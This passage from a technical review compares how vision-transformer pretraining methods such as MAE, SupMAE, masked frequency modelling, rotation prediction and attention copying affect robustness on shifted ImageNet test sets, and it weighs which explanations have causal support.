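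| ViT-B | Pretraining passes | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1,600 | 83.6 | 51.7 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| SupMAE | 400 | 83.6 | 48.1 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 36.0 |
| Supervised (DeiT) | – | 81.8 | 47.4 | 27.9 | 45.3 | 32.0 |

SupMAE averages 43.6 on the four shifted sets, 1.8 points above MAE and 4.2 above DeiT. It leads He and colleagues' stronger supervised network by only 2.0 points, and that network is better on corrupted images.

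SupMAE and MAE have the same standard accuracy, so higher accuracy can't explain SupMAE's better results on corrupted images and renditions. Its shorter pretraining probably can't either, since MAE's scores on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch hardly change between 300 and 1,600 epochs. SupMAE's decoder has one block instead of eight, but decoder depth made little difference to MAE's fine-tuned accuracy.

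The test procedure is a more serious problem. SupMAE's figures for MAE are identical to those that He and colleagues published, so the two networks may not have gone through the same tests. This could matter, because the same official DeiT weights average 39.4 in SupMAE's tests but 37.4 in those of Bachmann and colleagues. That difference is as large as SupMAE's lead over MAE.

SupMAE's lead over DeiT doesn't have this problem, but much of it follows from SupMAE being 1.8 points more accurate on ImageNet. At the rough slopes used earlier, that difference predicts leads of 4.3 points on ImageNet-R and 3.4 on ImageNet-Sketch, while the actual leads are 5.7 and 4.0. On ImageNet-C, DeiT is slightly better.

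A separate set of 200-pass runs tests each loss alone and both together, but only for ordinary accuracy. Reconstruction alone gives 82.4% after fine-tuning, labels alone 79.9% and both together 83.1%. Running these three networks on the shifted test sets would show the labels' effect on robustness much more clearly than the comparison with MAE's published scores does.

### Replacing hidden patches with other damage

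In *Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) replaced MAE's hidden patches with other kinds of image corruption. Their main method removes some of an image's spatial frequencies and trains the network to predict them.

Let $\mathcal{F}(x)$ be the table of frequencies in image *x*, with the lowest at the centre, and let *M* be 1 inside a circle of radius 16 and 0 outside it. The network receives one of two damaged images, chosen at random:

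$$x_{\text{low}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathcal{F}(x)\odot M),\qquad x_{\text{high}}=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\mathcal{F}(x)\odot(1-M))$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the tables entry by entry. The circle covers about 1.6% of the frequencies in a 224 × 224 pixel image, so $x_{\text{low}}$ is very blurry but has roughly the right colours. $x_{\text{high}}$ keeps the outlines but loses most of the colour and shading.

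Xie and colleagues compared this with three standard restoration tasks: enlarging an image shrunk to an eighth of its width and height, removing blur, and removing Gaussian noise. These networks had the same architecture, augmentations (crops and flips), loss and fine-tuning recipe, and differed only in how the input images were damaged. The MAE network was also pretrained for 300 passes.

| Pretraining task, ViT-B | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
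|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DeiT) | 81.8 | 48.5 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Predicting hidden patches (MAE) | 82.9 | 52.3 | 31.5 | 48.3 | 33.8 |
| Enlarging a shrunken image | 82.4 | 46.3 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 35.5 |
| Removing blur | 81.7 | 49.2 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 33.2 |
| Removing noise | 82.7 | 47.8 | 30.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| Predicting missing frequencies | 83.1 | 47.5 | 32.7 | 48.6 | 34.8 |

All four alternatives have a better mCE than MAE, by 3.1 to 6.0 points. Three of them are less accurate than MAE on clean images, so clean accuracy can't explain the difference. MAE is also more vulnerable to small pixel changes computed to mislead the network. Under one such attack, its accuracy is 11.2%, compared with 21.2% for DeiT and 24.4% for the missing-frequency network.

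Xie and colleagues conclude that pretraining on corrupted images is generally more robust than masked modelling. Their ImageNet-C results with ViT-B support this. On ImageNet-R, three of the alternatives to MAE beat it by less than a point, and deblurring does worse. On ImageNet-A, only the missing-frequency network beats MAE. None of the alternatives beats He and colleagues' supervised ViT-B on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, although enlarging comes within half a point of it on all three.

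ImageNet-C partly tests the denoising and deblurring networks on damage similar to what they saw in pretraining. It includes Gaussian noise and four kinds of blur, and shrinking and enlarging an image has an effect similar to blur or pixelation.

Resemblance doesn't predict the ranking, however. Deblurring gives the worst mCE of the four alternatives, even though more than a quarter of the corruptions are blurs. With a ResNet-50, denoising gives an mCE of 78.0, slightly worse than the 77.0 without pretraining, while the enlarging and missing-frequency tasks improve it to 73.6 and 74.2. Because mCE averages over 15 corruptions, a loss elsewhere can cancel out a gain on noise, so scores for each corruption are a better test of whether resemblance helps.

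The differences among the four alternatives are good evidence that the kind of damage affects robustness, because nothing else varies among them. The gap between them and MAE is harder to interpret because MAE also uses a different decoder and loss, and its encoder never receives a whole image during pretraining.

### Adding a self-supervised task to supervised training

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, started from supervised training and added a task that needs no labels. They turned each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the network had to identify the rotation as well as the class:

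$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rotation}}$$

Some researchers argue that training a network to predict an image's orientation encourages it to learn shape. Stripes are enough to identify a zebra, but they don't show whether it is upside down.

Adding the extra task when training a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 raised its accuracy on clean images from 94.7% to 95.5%, and its average accuracy across 19 kinds of corruption from 72.3% to 76.9%. The gain was 11.6 points for Gaussian noise, 11.4 for glass blur, 8.9 for contrast and 4.2 for frost. JPEG compression was the only corruption on which accuracy fell, and the drop was slight.

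A task that uses rotated photographs helped with noisy and blurred ones, even though they look nothing alike, so a useful pretraining task doesn't have to resemble the test corruption. But part of the gain may come from better accuracy overall, because the error rate fell by a similar proportion on clean images (about 15%) and corrupted ones (about 17%).

The rotation-prediction task also exposes the network to rotated images, which ordinary training lacks. Training a control network on rotated images without the rotation loss would separate the effect of the task from that of the augmentation. The experiment is also indirect evidence about pretraining, because the rotation loss stays active throughout training with labels. A network that learned to predict rotations first and was then fully fine-tuned might lose the benefit.

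### Copying and changing attention

Ponnock (2026) tested attention more directly in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* by copying it from one network to another. The teacher was an MAE ViT-S pretrained on ImageNet-100, and the students were split into three groups of three. The first group started with the teacher's weights and was fine-tuned. The second started from random weights and learned to classify images while matching the teacher's attention maps. The third also started from random weights but learned only to classify.

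The students that copied attention matched the teacher's maps almost perfectly. The KL divergence between student and teacher attention, which is 0 for identical maps, was 0.017 for these students, 1.65 for fine-tuned models and 2.15 for models trained from scratch.

Ponnock measures robustness as the share of ordinary accuracy that a network keeps on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2. This share is one minus the relative drop in accuracy, although the paper calls it "effective robustness".

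| Student | Ordinary accuracy | Share kept under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 84.6–85.0% | 41.7–42.0% |
| Copied attention, stopped early | 82.5–88.0% | 43.7–47.8% |
| Copied attention, full training | 87.9–88.5% | 48.5–49.0% |
| Fine-tuned from the teacher's weights | 89.0–89.3% | 49.1–49.6% |

With early stopping, the students that copied attention kept 1.8 to 5.8 points less of their accuracy than the fine-tuned ones. After all 300 passes, the gap shrank to between 0.1 and 1.1 points, while the copying students' attention barely changed. Most of the gap therefore came from stopping too soon, and comparing the students at a fixed number of passes could have made it look like an effect of the method.

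Ponnock then added a penalty that made attention more diverse, so that different patches drew on different parts of the image. The strongest penalty shifted attention diversity by half the gap between the copied and the fine-tuned attention, in the direction away from the fine-tuned networks. At equal ordinary accuracy, robustness changed by less than one point on average at each of the four penalty strengths, with no trend from weak to strong.

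The experiment bears on Park and colleagues' account because it manipulates nearly the same trait they measured, which is whether attention depends on the patch being updated. But with only three students per setting, each average was uncertain by between 2.6 and 7.7 points either way, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. The penalty also only made attention more diverse, and making an MAE network's attention as uniform as MoCo's might have a different effect.

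Results from the students trained from scratch suggest a larger role for attention than Ponnock gives it. Copying the teacher's attention maps raised the share of accuracy kept under shift from about 42% to 49%. Higher ordinary accuracy explains some of this gain, but perhaps not all, because the copying students already kept between 43.7% and 48.0% partway through training, when their ordinary accuracy was 82.5%. Some of that lead could come from comparing unfinished networks with finished ones, since in one case Ponnock found that an unfinished network kept two points more than a finished one of equal accuracy.

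The benefit doesn't extend to corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, fully trained students with copied attention kept about 71% of their accuracy, compared with 72% for a student trained from scratch and 75% for a fine-tuned one. The 72% and 75% figures each come from a single network.

### Which explanations have causal support?

The evidence for an effect on robustness is strongest for augmentation, if the term includes any deliberate change to the training images. The four restoration tasks differ only in how they change the images. The gains from stronger augmentation on ImageNet-R and from cropping before shuffling in MoCo also support this.

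It is still uncertain whether augmentation explains DINO's six-point lead over MAE in mCE. A direct test would pretrain MAE with DINO's colour changes and blur, pretrain DINO with only crops and flips, and fine-tune both the same way. He et al. and *SupMAE* each tried colour changes with masked pretraining and saw no gain in ordinary accuracy, but that is weak evidence about accuracy on corrupted images.

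One possible explanation for MAE's weakness on corrupted images is that its encoder receives only clean patches during pretraining, whereas MSN and the restoration networks receive altered images. Masking alone doesn't explain the weakness, because MSN also hides patches and its mCE is 46.6. Nor does reconstruction alone, because the restoration networks also reconstruct images and do better. SupMAE's encoder receives clean patches too, so its mCE of 48.1 would count against the clean-patch explanation if a test alongside MAE confirmed that figure.

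The evidence that labels affect robustness is weaker. SupMAE's advantage may disappear when models are tested with the same procedure, and the effect of labels seems to depend on the rest of the loss. When Zhong and colleagues trained a supervised network to also spread out its features, it became more robust to shuffling, even though the labels were unchanged.

Greater diversity of attention across patches had no detectable effect on robustness, but training a student to copy a teacher's complete attention pattern improved results on natural shifts. Attention maps are computed from a network's features and carry information about them, so matching the maps may have made the student more robust by leading it to learn better features. In that case, the attention pattern itself would matter less than the features the student learned by copying it.
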